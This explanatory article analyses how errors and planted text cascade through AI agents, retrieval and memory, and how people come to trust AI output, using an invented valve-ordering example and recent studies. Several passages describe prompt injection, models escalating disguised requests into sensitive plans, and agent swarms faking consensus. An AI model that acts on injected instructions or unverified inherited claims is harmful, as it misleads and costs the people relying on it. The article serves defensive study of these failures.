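# Cascading failures in AI applications: how bad outputs become trusted inputs

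## What does it mean for a bad AI output to become a trusted input?

A cascading failure, or cascade, occurs in an AI application when one component's bad output causes later components to fail. For example, one program summarises a letter wrongly, another uses the summary to answer a question, and a person or another program acts on the answer. Such chains have become possible because AI applications now read a good deal of text, code and records that other AI systems wrote. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey of AI in medicine, describes a cascade as a case where one agent's error "becomes another agent's trusted input".

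### The components

A language model is a program that has learned the statistical patterns of a very large body of text and produces new text in response to the text it receives. On its own, it can only write text. An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to carry out a task. *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2025) takes this definition from the AI company Anthropic. A tool is any software the model can call on, such as a search engine, a database or a program that places orders. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, divides the loop into planning, acting and observing the outcome, after which the agent plans again. Observing matters most for cascades because whatever a tool returns goes into the model's input, and the agent bases its next plan on it.

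Text also reaches the model by two other routes, retrieval and agent memory. Retrieval means fetching documents and placing them in the model's input before it answers. Agent memory stores notes from earlier work, which the application later feeds back to the model. The model receives the user's request, the fetched documents and the old notes as one run of text. In a prompt injection attack, somebody exploits this by placing text in the input that the model wrongly treats as an instruction, such as a line on a web page telling the agent to forward the user's email. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) treats such attacks as evidence that many AI systems do not reliably tell data from instructions.

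In computer security, integrity means that data and instructions are correct and that nobody has improperly altered them. A trust boundary is a point where data passes between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust, such as where an outside email enters a company's records. Careful designers check data at these boundaries.

### An invented example

An imaginary manufacturer buys a brass valve from a supplier. The supplier emails a notice that it will stop making the valve with a blue handle from 1 March but will keep selling the version with a red handle. An AI mail assistant reads the notice and saves a one-line summary to the manufacturer's knowledge base, saying that the supplier will discontinue the brass valve on 1 March. The summary omits that this applies only to the blue-handled version.

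A week later, a production planner asks the company's help agent whether the valve will be available in spring. The help agent retrieves the summary and answers no. A purchasing agent receives this answer, orders 2,000 steel valves from another maker, and enters "brass valve discontinued" as the reason. In April, an employee has doubts and asks the help agent to check the original summary. The search finds two company documents that agree, the summary and the purchase order. They look like two sources, but the order was placed because of the summary, so it adds no evidence. Only a provenance record showing where each document's claim came from and what had happened to it since would reveal this.

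The mail assistant is the only component that misread anything. The help agent accurately reported what the knowledge base contained, and the purchasing agent's order would have been sensible if the company had been about to lose its valve.

Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms about practice as of mid-2026. They found that organisations rarely linked agents together by design, with coding the main exception, but that agents working for different people could interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases. The knowledge base in this example is therefore realistic, but the automatic handover from the help agent to purchasing is somewhat more advanced than the practice they found.

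### What counts as a cascade

In a cascade, one component produces a bad output, another accepts it, and that acceptance has a further effect. Reid and colleagues define "cascading reliability failures" similarly, as erroneous outputs that another agent accepts as valid input and that then travel downstream. If the help agent had ignored the summary, the error would have stayed in the company's files without causing a cascade.

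Accepting a claim should mean more than repeating it. Suppose the help agent had answered that a note calls the valve discontinued but that the supplier's current price list still shows it. The answer would contain the false claim but not rely on it. *From Spark to Fire* (2026), a paper that models how errors spread among groups of agents, uses "adoption" only when the claim becomes "a functional premise" of what an agent writes. A researcher who only counts repetitions of a false sentence will include agents that quote it to reject it, and will miss a purchasing agent that acts on the claim without restating it.

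A component often accepts a claim only because an earlier component produced it or let it through. This is trust inheritance. The summary was treated as a company record because it was in the knowledge base, although nobody had compared it with the notice. Raghavan and Schneier describe the same pattern within a single agent, where each tool call implicitly trusts the stages before it.

Up to the purchase order, the example is a one-way chain, and correcting the summary before the planner asks protects every later step. By April the chain has become a feedback loop, in which a system's output later returns as its own input. Correction is now harder because deleting the summary leaves the claim in the purchase order, and an assistant could write a new summary from the order.

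The starting error may be an accident or the result of tampering. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes a detection agent that reports harmless network traffic as a coordinated attack. The defence agents that receive the alert treat it as authoritative and start shutting down services. The alert could be a hallucination (a fluent invention by the model) or an attacker could have injected it, and the defence agents would respond the same way to either. But an attacker can choose wording that is likely to be accepted and try again if it fails, so a low rate of spread for accidental errors gives little assurance that planted errors will also rarely spread.

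Cascades also differ from common-cause failures, in which several components fail because they share a flaw, without passing errors to one another. If three agents built on the same model each read the supplier's notice and dropped the qualification, the company would hold the same false claim in three places without any cascade. Reid and colleagues list this shared weakness separately, as "model monoculture", and the Gradient Institute's earlier *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) also treats cascading reliability failures and monoculture collapse as distinct failure modes. Cutting the connection between two agents stops a cascade but doesn't fix a shared flaw, which requires a different model or method. The two kinds of failure can also combine, since a checking agent with the same flaw as the mail assistant will miss the error and pass the bad summary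 along.

### Why nothing stops

When ordinary software crashes, it usually halts or returns an error code, and whatever depends on it halts too or switches to a fallback. The valve summary triggers none of this. It is grammatical, has a date and a subject, and fits the field in the knowledge base, so a program that checks the entry's format will find nothing wrong.

Numbers and database results can also be wrong without any visible error. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a database query which runs cleanly but groups the records by the wrong key. The user gets a table that answers a different question from the one they asked.

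Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, measured how common such failures are when agents fetch data. They sent plausible but slightly mistaken requests to 15 public research APIs (interfaces through which one program requests data from another). Eleven responded to at least one such mistake with a success code and a result that did not match the request. Typically the service ignored a misnamed filter and counted everything, which in the worst case gave a number 691 times too large. They then planted similar faults in their own test catalogue. Seven openly available models, working as agents without any safeguard, reported a wrong count in 74.0% of the faulty runs, and three GPT-5.6 models from OpenAI did little better at 70.2%. The test was hard because the catalogue returned only a total, and asking again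 produced the same wrong total. An agent could have found the fault only by sending further queries designed to expose an inconsistency.

Passing a test can be equally uninformative. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines code that passes its unit tests, the small automatic checks programmers run on individual pieces of a program, but still falls short on security. It reports 170 confirmed silent failures in 1,030 execution traces from seven agent frameworks. In the multi-agent systems, an omission at one stage could carry through to later stages.

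A language model can also hide an error by turning it into plausible text. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, documents a case from a personal assistant system in daily use. A malformed character in some collected web text broke a request, and the system correctly produced an error message. A logging mistake then stored that message where the next stage expected research notes. The model at that stage, which had instructions to look for themes across the notes, found error codes and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had not occurred at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The system sent this analysis to the user as a routine digest. Wu uses the term "fail-plausible" for this pattern, in which a system converts an internal error into coherent, false output.

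Wu collected 22 silent incidents from eight weeks of operation. People who noticed something odd in the output caught roughly 70% of them, while the system's 4,286 unit tests caught almost none. The tests' catch rate is low partly because Wu counted only incidents that had already slipped past the automatic checks. All the incidents also come from one system, and its own operators classified them. Still, the 70% figure suggests that people did most of the detection once the tests had failed, which is worrying for any application that passes its output to another program instead of a person.

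A crash protects whatever is downstream by interrupting the service, but a plausible error leaves the service running. Kasneci and Kasneci add that such errors can also weaken the means of correcting them. The April check in the valve example shows how, since the search for confirmation found something the original error had caused. The Kasneci and Kasneci paper is a perspective piece and doesn't estimate how often this happens.

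### Where the idea comes from

Engineers studied cascading failure long before anyone built an AI agent. Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, trace the concept to power grids and networks of connected devices, where one component's malfunction can spread to others that depend on it. In a grid, a line that trips pushes its load onto neighbouring lines, which may then overload and trip as well. Xing and Lin apply the idea to AI with a stack of eleven layers, from hardware at the bottom to agents at the top. They expect faults to travel upward more often than downward because the upper layers depend on the lower ones. The analogy explains how faults spread better than it explains how they appear to operators, who can see that a tripped line carries no current but may miss a fault in the help agent because it keeps answering questions.

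The idea entered mainstream security guidance on 10 December 2025, when OWASP (2025), an open community that publishes widely used lists of software risks, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications with input from more than 100 contributors. Sotiropoulos, who co-led the work, summarises entry ASI08, "Cascading Failures", as the case where "a single fault or malicious event propagates across interlinked agents". The trade publication SC Media reports that the full document lists feedback loops among the observable symptoms. The evidence behind the entry was thin at the time. In their launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario say that the ten risks are not theoretical, but they give a named incident for only six of them, and cascading failures is not one of the six.

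Two months earlier, Raghavan and Schneier had given a more general argument for expecting such failures. They start from the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which the US Air Force colonel John Boyd devised to describe how fighter pilots make decisions. Analysts who used the scheme could largely trust the observations. Fooling radar means contending with physics, but an agent observes text, which can contain any claim. They therefore argue that curing hallucination would not be enough, since an agent that accurately interprets corrupt input will still produce corrupt output, as the help agent did. The problem compounds over time because agents keep histories and other stored state: "Poisoned states generate poisoned outputs, which poison future states." The model also cannot enforce a trust boundary, because it has no mechanism for marking some parts of its input as more privileged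 than others.

They conclude that integrity has to be part of a system's architecture from the start, and that present agents can have only two of three qualities: fast, smart and secure. The essay reports no measurements and focuses on attackers throughout, though its point about corrupt input applies equally to honest mistakes. The three-way trade-off is easier to dispute. It assumes that checking must be slow because AI cannot be relied on to do it, but some checks need no AI. Dip and colleagues use ordinary code to check a count by confirming that the number of records that meet a condition plus the number that do not equals the total. Kasneci and Kasneci propose that software outside the model decide which actions an agent may take. Neither measure would have helped the manufacturer much, because a sentence about a valve contains no sum to check and the purchasing agent had permission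 to order valves.

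## Why do models and people accept what an AI system tells them?

In the valve example, the help agent and the purchasing agent both accepted a claim that the supplier's email would have corrected. Agents accept such claims partly because of how language models receive text, and partly because of what earlier components do to the text before passing it on. Experiments and a growing number of invented references in print show that people who supervise AI systems also tend to accept too much.

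### One input for everything

A language model receives requests, fetched documents and stored notes as one sequence of text, so developers mark where each part begins and ends. They also train models to give some parts more weight than others, but this weighting is a learned tendency and can fail on wording that the training did not cover. By contrast, a well-written database program sends a customer's name to the database separately from the command, so that no name can run as a command.

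*Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) describes the same problem in text that other software has extracted. A program that reads the words in a photograph passes them on as plain text, which developers often assume is neutral. Once the application merges that text with the rest of the model's input, a sentence on a sign in the photograph can look like a request from the user. Merging also hides honest mistakes, because nothing in the combined sequence shows the model whether a summary was careful or careless.

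### Trust inheritance

Schwarz tested for trust inheritance by sending text prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, an experimental DeepSeek chat model and a small Microsoft model between 20 August and 10 September 2025. Each model generally received a single-turn prompt 100 times and a longer exchange 50 times, always in a fresh session. Schwarz imitated earlier components by supplying the text they would plausibly have produced, such as the words an image reader would have extracted. Schwarz mainly measured whether the model went beyond interpreting an indirect or disguised request and wrote usable code or a concrete plan for something sensitive. Models repeatedly did so, treating an intention they had inferred as though somebody had authorised it. Schwarz sorts the results into 41 patterns, some of them theoretical and untested.

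Schwarz's study shows that a model can accept such text, but it connected no tools and included no chain of components, so it doesn't show how often a working system would deliver such text to a model or act on the model's answer. In most of the experiments, any response that counted as an escalation also counted as a policy override, so high rates on both are one finding. The models tested are also more than a year old.

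Trust inheritance also has an ordinary cause that has little to do with security. A later component usually receives a conclusion without the evidence for it. The help agent had the summary but not the supplier's notice. To compare them, it would have needed access to the mailbox and a reason to look there. Designers split work between components so that none has to repeat what the others did.

Summaries make the later check harder because they drop doubts and sources. The mail assistant had already dropped the valve's version, and the purchase order then left out the supplier and the date, leaving only "brass valve discontinued". Someone who reads the order cannot tell that the claim is based on an email. If the mail assistant had added "possibly only the blue version", a later summary could easily have cut those words to save space. The claim would then look more certain without any new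 evidence.

In *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose that agents keep this information separate from their prose. They use "belief" for any claim that a system stores and acts on, and they want each belief to carry a record of what changed it, on what evidence and from which source. They argue for these records in a position paper and do not measure how much the records would help.

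### Agreement among agents

Peer conformity is the tendency to move towards an answer because others have given it. Li and colleagues warn that repeated exposure to a wrong claim can lead a group of agents to settle on it, even when each message has only a weak effect. Agreement is much stronger evidence when the agents reached their answers independently.

Suppose the manufacturer initially considers it equally likely that the valve will be discontinued or not, and that an agent reading the notice gets it right 80% of the time. One report of discontinuation multiplies the odds of discontinuation by 0.8/0.2, or 4. Three independent reports multiply them by 64, which makes discontinuation about 98% likely. But if the second and third agents only read the first agent's report, the odds are still 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. The three messages look the same in both cases, so a model given only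 the messages cannot determine which figure applies.

An agent can conform without being gullible. Suppose the agents report in turn, and the first two each read the notice and wrongly conclude that the valve is being discontinued. The third agent reads the notice correctly. The two earlier reports give odds of 16 to 1 for discontinuation, and its own reading only cuts them to 4 to 1, so it is sensible for it to report "discontinued" too. The fourth agent then sees three matching reports, although the third added no evidence. Economists call this an informational cascade, whether the answer is right or wrong. In this example, the first two agents will both be wrong 4% of the time, and when they are, adding more agents after them won't correct the error.

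An attacker can produce the same effect deliberately. Li and colleagues describe a seller who controls a group of agents in an online auction and has them bid and comment until a real buyer concludes that the item is in demand, even though the buyer has learned nothing about the item itself. An authoritative tone can also make a weak claim more persuasive, and models tend to favour their own writing, but the appearance of wide support is especially easy to fake when one person can run many agents.

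### A model's own earlier mistakes

A model can also mislead itself. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from the simple assumption that a model gets each step of a task right with the same probability *p* and that one mistake ruins the task. The probability of completing *t* steps is then *p* to the power *t*, which falls to one half after about ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps. That is about 69 steps for a model that gets 99% of steps right and 693 for one that gets 99.9% right.

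The models they tested did worse than this because their accuracy fell during the task, which was deliberately simple. Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn it got one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but by turn 15 even the best model in this comparison, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half its runs.

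To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. They scored each turn only on whether the model added the new number correctly to its previous total, so earlier errors did not count against it. With a fully correct history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. As the share of wrong answers in the history rose, their accuracy at that turn fell. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it arises because models are trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and after many mistakes that may be another mistake.

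Larger models were still affected by their earlier wrong answers, but models that reason before answering were not. With this "thinking" mode on, Qwen3 models kept a stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Asking models to re-check their own totals worked much less well, because some made new errors while checking. Reasoning models are now common, so the 2025 result probably overstates the problem for today's strongest systems, at least on sums.

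A later experiment on a more realistic task found a smaller effect. *The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) studied agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Qwen3-8B completed 40.1% of its tasks when it made no failed moves, but only 6.7% when failed moves and their error messages filled at least 40% of the history. Task difficulty could account for much of that gap, because hard tasks cause both failed moves and failed tasks. Wang and colleagues therefore paused runs partway through, inserted failed moves that left the simulated house unchanged, and let the agent continue. One inserted failure lowered the success rate by 4.3 to 4.7 percentage points, and three lowered it by 8.2 to 8.8. But neutral text of the same length also lowered the success rate, and the failures lowered it by only 1.9 to 3.8 points more. The experiment does not explain the whole gap,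 because it inserted at most three failures, fewer than in a history two-fifths full of them. It suggests that a good part of what looks like self-conditioning in everyday logs comes from long inputs and difficult tasks.

In the same experiment, removing a failure raised the success rate by 2.0 to 2.5 points. But *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that when small models that call tools tried again after a failed call was deleted, they repeated exactly the same call 2.6 times as often, with no change in how many tasks they completed. If a model always gives the same output for the same input, restoring the original input makes it repeat the failed call. The input after a failure therefore has to differ from the original without showing the failed call.

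### People who defer to machines

Automation bias is the habit of deferring to a machine's answer instead of checking it. It can lead someone to act on a false alarm, or to overlook a fault because no alarm sounded. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied a slower version of this bias by testing whether working with a biased AI changes the judgments people make on their own. Their experiments had 1,401 participants.

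In the first experiment, 50 people saw arrays of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, happier or sadder. Exactly half the arrays were sadder, but the participants chose "sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it chose "sad" for 65% of new arrays. The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent, and the slight lean towards "sad" was one of the few patterns that helped predict them. When they trained the network on accurate labels with the same 3-point lean, it reproduced the lean without enlarging it.

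A new group of 50 people then did the task with this network. They gave their own answer first, saw the network's answer, and could then change their minds. Over the session, their first answers drifted towards "sad", which they chose 49.9% of the time beforehand and 56.3% of the time while working with the AI. This is a large effect by the usual standards of psychology (a standardised difference of 0.84). In the last block of trials, the figure reached 61.4%. Another group, who saw other people's answers instead, showed no such drift.

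Whether participants changed their answers on the spot depended more on whether they believed they were disagreeing with an AI than on the answers they were shown. They switched in 11.3% of disagreements with another person and in 32.7% of disagreements with the network. When Glickman and Sharot labeled human answers as coming from an AI, the switching rate was 31.8%. When they labeled the network's answers as human, it was 16.8%.

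In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what share of a cloud of moving dots was travelling to the right, and worked in turn with an accurate, a biased and an erratic algorithm. The accurate one reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. The biased one, which overestimated by about 25 points, raised their own estimates by about 2 points. Both effects were modest and, by the researchers' measures, equally strong, but the participants reported that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more.

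A third experiment used the image generator Stable Diffusion, which drew financial managers as white men 85% of the time. After briefly viewing such images, 100 participants picked a white man as the most likely financial manager in 38.2% of trials, up from 32.4%. A control group that viewed abstract patterns showed no such effect.

The experiments involved quick judgments with little at stake, and nobody knows how long the effects last. They also ran only one cycle, from people to a machine and on to other people, without retraining the machine on the last group's answers. The results still matter for human oversight, because an employee who has worked beside a biased system for months may have picked up its bias, and will then miss the errors that a second opinion should catch.

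### Invented citations

Outside the laboratory, it is often hard to tell whether a person accepted an AI error, because someone must first establish the truth. References are an exception, since a cited paper either exists or doesn't. In May 2025, the US government's "Make America Healthy Again" commission published a report on children's health with more than 500 citations. Reporters at the news site NOTUS found seven that did not seem to exist. Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist whom the report credited with a paper on anxiety in adolescents, told them she had not written it. The *Washington Post* then found traces of OpenAI's software in the web addresses of some references. The White House described the problems as formatting issues, and the government posted a corrected version.

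The traces are strong evidence that staff used AI, but the administration did not say whether they had. Anyone who handled the draft could have tested a reference by searching for its title. They may not have done so because a reference with real researchers' names, a plausible journal and a date looks as if someone has already checked it. The reporters did not make that assumption, and they asked the supposed authors. The same thing can happen to specialists in the subject. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI…*, reported that the consultancy's document was itself full of AI hallucinations.

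*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares two large 2026 audits that tried to count fabricated references in research papers. A team led by Maxim Topaz, writing in *The Lancet*, found 4,046 of them in 2,810 biomedical papers out of about 2.5 million. The share of papers containing at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references in four collections of papers and estimated that 146,932 invented references would enter those collections in 2025 alone.

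Both audits of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, found that invented references rose steeply from the middle of 2024, but their estimates of the rate differ widely. The *Lancet* figures for early 2026 imply roughly one invented reference in 9,000, while Zhao and colleagues put the rate some months earlier at 0.27%, or one in 370. Their methods explain at least some of the difference. The *Lancet* team identified individual fakes and had people verify the results. Zhao and colleagues counted references whose titles matched nothing in the scholarly databases, then subtracted the rate from before chatbots, without determining which references were fake. The first method will miss some fakes, and the second will also count references that have become harder to match since 2022 for other reasons. In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill lean towards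 the higher rate, estimating that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 may contain invalid AI-generated references.

A small audit can also miss fabricated references simply because it fails to extract them. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) rechecked 50 survey papers about AI and attributed 13 fabricated references to four of them. The first version of the audit had extracted no citations from three of those four. Even the worst paper had only seven fakes among 336 references. This fits Zhao and colleagues' data, in which the growth came mainly from papers where fewer than a tenth of the references were untraceable. A reader who checks a handful of references in such a paper will probably find that all of them are real.

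### Why approval weakens with volume

Peer reviewers can miss invented references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 probably fabricated references that the detection company GPTZero found in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2025, after three to five experts had reviewed each paper. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent one. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references get past the moderators of the preprint server arXiv, whose job does not include auditing reference lists. They also followed 2,241 biology preprints into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there after peer review and editing.

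People accept what an AI system tells them partly because it is hard to keep up a check that almost never finds an error. *GhostCite* (2026) argues that verifying the 30 to 50 references in a typical paper would ask too much of already overstretched reviewers. At the rate Zhao and colleagues give for PubMed Central, a reviewer who looked up 40 references per paper would find an invented one about once in nine papers, or once in some 360 searches. At the *Lancet* team's rate, it would take more than 200 papers. As the AI improves, checks find errors even less often. The same problem affects an employee who approves an agent's actions all day. If 498 of 500 requests are fine, clicking "approve" without reading will look like good judgment nearly every time.

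People can miss a chatbot's errors even when they know to look for them. Topaz, who researches medical AI, began the *Lancet* audit after nearly publishing a false citation, according to *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, an interview by 林 (2026) for a Chinese business newspaper. Topaz had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and, knowing that chatbots invent things, had checked the citations specifically. The chatbot had still added a false one, which Topaz missed and a journal editor caught.

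### Whether later papers repeat them

An invented reference starts a cascade only if someone else relies on it. Topaz told the interviewer that 98.4% of the affected papers had been neither corrected nor retracted at the time of the team's audit, and that other papers were still citing some of them. However, a paper can cite one of them without repeating the invented reference. Topaz is more worried about review articles, which had about 57% more invented references per paper than other articles, because people who write clinical guidelines rely on reviews.

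The best-known example of direct repetition is "Education Governance and Datafication", a nonexistent article attributed to Ben Williamson and Nelli Piattoeva. Williamson told *The Observer* that it had acquired a "life of its own", according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI is Inventing Academic Articles* (2026). Tay reports in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that it had collected 43 citations in Google Scholar. Information Matters explains that scholarly search services also index works they know only from other papers' reference lists. A researcher who checks the title therefore finds an entry that makes the reference look credible, much as the help agent's search in April turned up the purchase order.

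People repeated fake references before AI chatbots came into use. Retraction Watch (2017), in *The "phantom reference"*, described a non-existent paper on scientific writing, in a non-existent journal, that had gathered almost 400 citations. AI adds a second explanation for repetition, because several authors could get the same fake from a chatbot without reading one another. Digital Humanities Now's summary of *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* describes the Williamson reference as a predictable recombination of real authors, journals and keywords. When AI wrote ten new essays on the subject for the study, one of them contained the most common version of the reference exactly. Repetition of this kind would be a common-cause failure, and correcting the first paper would not stop it. Citation counts don't show whether authors copied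 the reference from one another or got it from a chatbot.

Even one of the audits relied on trust inheritance. Where the databases had no match, Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar gave consistent evidence that several papers had cited the same title. This is a reasonable way to avoid accusing authors who cite obscure but genuine works. But a fake can pass the audit once enough papers have repeated it, so the method is weakest on the fakes that have spread furthest.

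### When trust is warranted

Accepting AI output without checking it is often reasonable. Most AI output that people use is good enough for its purpose, and Glickman and Sharot's participants became more accurate when the algorithm was accurate. An assistant saves no time if someone has to compare every summary with the original. A check is worthwhile when the chance of an error, multiplied by the share of errors the check would catch and by the loss an error would cause, exceeds the cost of the check. If 2% of the mail assistant's summaries are wrong and a mistaken order for 2,000 valves would cost €10,000, a call to the supplier that catches nearly every such error is worth almost €200. Checking an assistant that sorts newsletters is worth almost nothing, because its errors cause so little loss.

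Models also reject and repair many errors. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,259 recorded runs of agents that worked on websites and in desktop programs. The agents made 1,403 errors and recovered from 725 of them (52%) without outside help, often within a few steps. Duan and colleagues conclude that an overseer should step in only where recovery looks unlikely. The rate varied widely, however, and an agent built on GPT-5 recovered from 66 of its 201 errors in the web tasks. These agents also had an advantage that the help agent lacked. When an agent types a city into the wrong box, the next screenshot shows it there, but a false summary in a knowledge base doesn't change in any way that reveals the error.

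A person or model with well-calibrated trust accepts correct outputs more readily than wrong ones, gives more weight to sources with a better record, counts three copies of one claim as one piece of evidence, and checks more carefully when the stakes are higher. Participants in the dots experiment were not this well calibrated, since a biased algorithm influenced them as much as an accurate one.

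A reviewer's approval rate is a poor measure of calibration. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs and 50 are wrong. One reviewer approves 950 at random and lets through about 47 or 48 errors. Another checks the sources, rejects 40 of the wrong outputs and 10 good ones, and lets through 10 errors. Both have an approval rate of 95%. To tell them apart, a manager has to know which outputs were wrong, and the practical way to know is to plant errors and see who catches them. The same test works on an agent if the tester counts how often it uses the planted claims as premises and how often it rejects true ones.

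## When does an error spread through a group of AI agents, and when does it die out?

An agent that reads a false claim may adopt it, ignore it or correct it. Whether the error spreads through a group depends on how often agents do each of these things and on which agents read each other's output. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues) adapts an epidemic model to teams of agents and derives a simple condition for when an error should spread. Experiments support part of this condition, but they also suggest that the outcome depends heavily on how readily agents accept the particular claim, a rate that the condition treats as fixed.

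### The model

Xie and colleagues follow a single false claim, such as "the brass valve is discontinued", through a network of agents that works in rounds. A matrix *A* records who reads whom. The entry *a*ᵢⱼ is 1 if agent *i* receives what agent *j* writes, and 0 otherwise. In each round, each reader of an agent that holds the claim adopts it from that agent with probability β. An agent that already holds the claim drops it with probability δ, because it forgets, corrects itself or consults an outside source.

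Let *s*ᵢ(*t*) be the probability that agent *i* holds the claim in round *t*. One round later the probability is

*s*ᵢ(*t*+1) = (1 − δ) *s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β *a*ᵢⱼ *s*ⱼ(*t*))]

The part before the plus sign is the chance that the agent held the claim and kept it. The rest is the chance that it didn't hold the claim but adopts it now. The symbol ∏ multiplies the chances that each exposure fails, so one minus that product is the chance that at least one succeeds. With β = 0.37, an agent that reads two colleagues who both hold the claim has a 0.63 × 0.63, or about 0.40, chance of not adopting it, and so about a 0.60 chance of adopting it.

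While few agents hold the claim, an agent rarely meets it twice in the same round, and the chances of adoption roughly add up. Once the early pattern has settled, each round multiplies the expected number of holders by about

1 − δ + βρ(*A*)

where ρ(*A*), the spectral radius of the matrix, depends only on who reads whom. The claim grows if this factor is above 1, which happens when βρ(*A*) exceeds δ. If βρ(*A*) is smaller than δ, the claim fades.

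### What the spectral radius measures

Suppose one agent writes a message, and in every round each agent sends a copy of everything it has just received to all its readers. The spectral radius is the factor by which the number of copies grows per round in the long run.

If two agents read each other, one copy of an error passes back and forth, so ρ is 1. If four agents all read each other, each copy becomes three every round, so ρ is 3. If a supervisor reads three workers who read only the supervisor, ρ is √3, or about 1.7, per round. One copy from the supervisor becomes three, and each worker sends one back, so the supervisor has three copies after two rounds.

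### Four agents who all read each other

Suppose one of four such agents adopts the valve claim. Xie and colleagues estimated β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025 for groups in which everyone reads everyone. With those values, the early growth factor is 1 − 0.025 + 0.37 × 3, or about 2.1. If the agents are more sceptical (β = 0.1) and drop the claim half the time (δ = 0.5), the factor is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. Working through the full formula gives these expected numbers of agents holding the claim:

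| Round | β = 0.37, δ = 0.025 | β = 0.1, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 0.45 |

Growth in the credulous group slows because hardly anyone is left to persuade, and the number of agents holding the claim levels off at about 3.9. Better recovery alone could not have prevented the early growth. Because βρ is 1.11, each agent would on average pass the claim to more than one colleague even if it dropped the claim after a single round, so the factor would stay above 1. To prevent the early growth, the agents would have to be harder to persuade. If they drop the claim half the time, for instance, β must fall below 0.17.

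These are averages, and an error that fades on average can still do damage. In the sceptical group, the chance that at least one colleague adopts the claim in the first round is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. If that colleague is the purchasing agent, the company may buy 2,000 steel valves before the claim dies out.

### One-way chains

A strictly one-way chain, in which each agent reads only the one before it, has a spectral radius of 0 because every copy of an error eventually stops at the last agent. The growth factor is 1 − δ, so no value of β satisfies the condition for growth. Xie and colleagues built their chain of five agents this way, yet the text they planted reached 92% of the agents.

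The result is consistent with the mathematics. The condition tests whether a claim can sustain itself by circulating, but a claim can reach the end of a chain without circulating, as long as it survives each handover once. At the β of 0.92 that Xie and colleagues estimated for the chain, a claim has a 72% chance (0.92⁴) of surviving four handovers in a single pass, and repeated rounds give it further chances. At a β of 0.5, the chance in a single pass is 6%. The danger in a chain therefore depends on its length and on how readily each agent accepts what it receives, and there is no threshold between safe and unsafe.

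For the same reason, a higher ρ doesn't always mean that more agents will be affected by the end of a task. Xie and colleagues also tested a chain in which each agent had a 30% chance of being able to write back to the one before. A single such link raises ρ from 0 to 1, but the planted text reached 82% of the agents, fewer than in the plain chain. An engineer who used ρ to compare designs would rank the plain chain as the safest, and could badly underestimate how far an error at its first step would spread.

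### How good the fitted numbers are

To get the values 0.37 and 0.025, Xie and colleagues planted a random, meaningless codeword and counted an agent as infected if its output contained the codeword exactly. An agent has no reason to doubt a codeword, so β here measures how readily agents copy text, which is narrower than how readily they believe a false claim. The groups had five members, so ρ was 4 and the growth factor was about 2.5. The example above applies the same values to four agents as an illustration.

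The close match between model and data is also less impressive than it looks. Each experiment lasted five rounds, with 20 runs per arrangement, and the researchers fitted two parameters to only four averaged points. The fitted curve for the all-to-all group typically missed by about 4 percentage points. The calculation started every agent at the group's average, so it ignored where in a chain the codeword began. When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to logs of real attacks, the typical miss rose to about 17 percentage points.

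The estimates vary as well. For teams built with AutoGen, a Microsoft framework in which agents share one conversation, one fit to attack logs gave β = 0.363 and δ = 0.002, and another gave 0.26 and 0.10. For four agents, these fits imply growth factors of 2.1 and 1.7. Because both predict growth, it is more certain that the error spreads than how fast it does.

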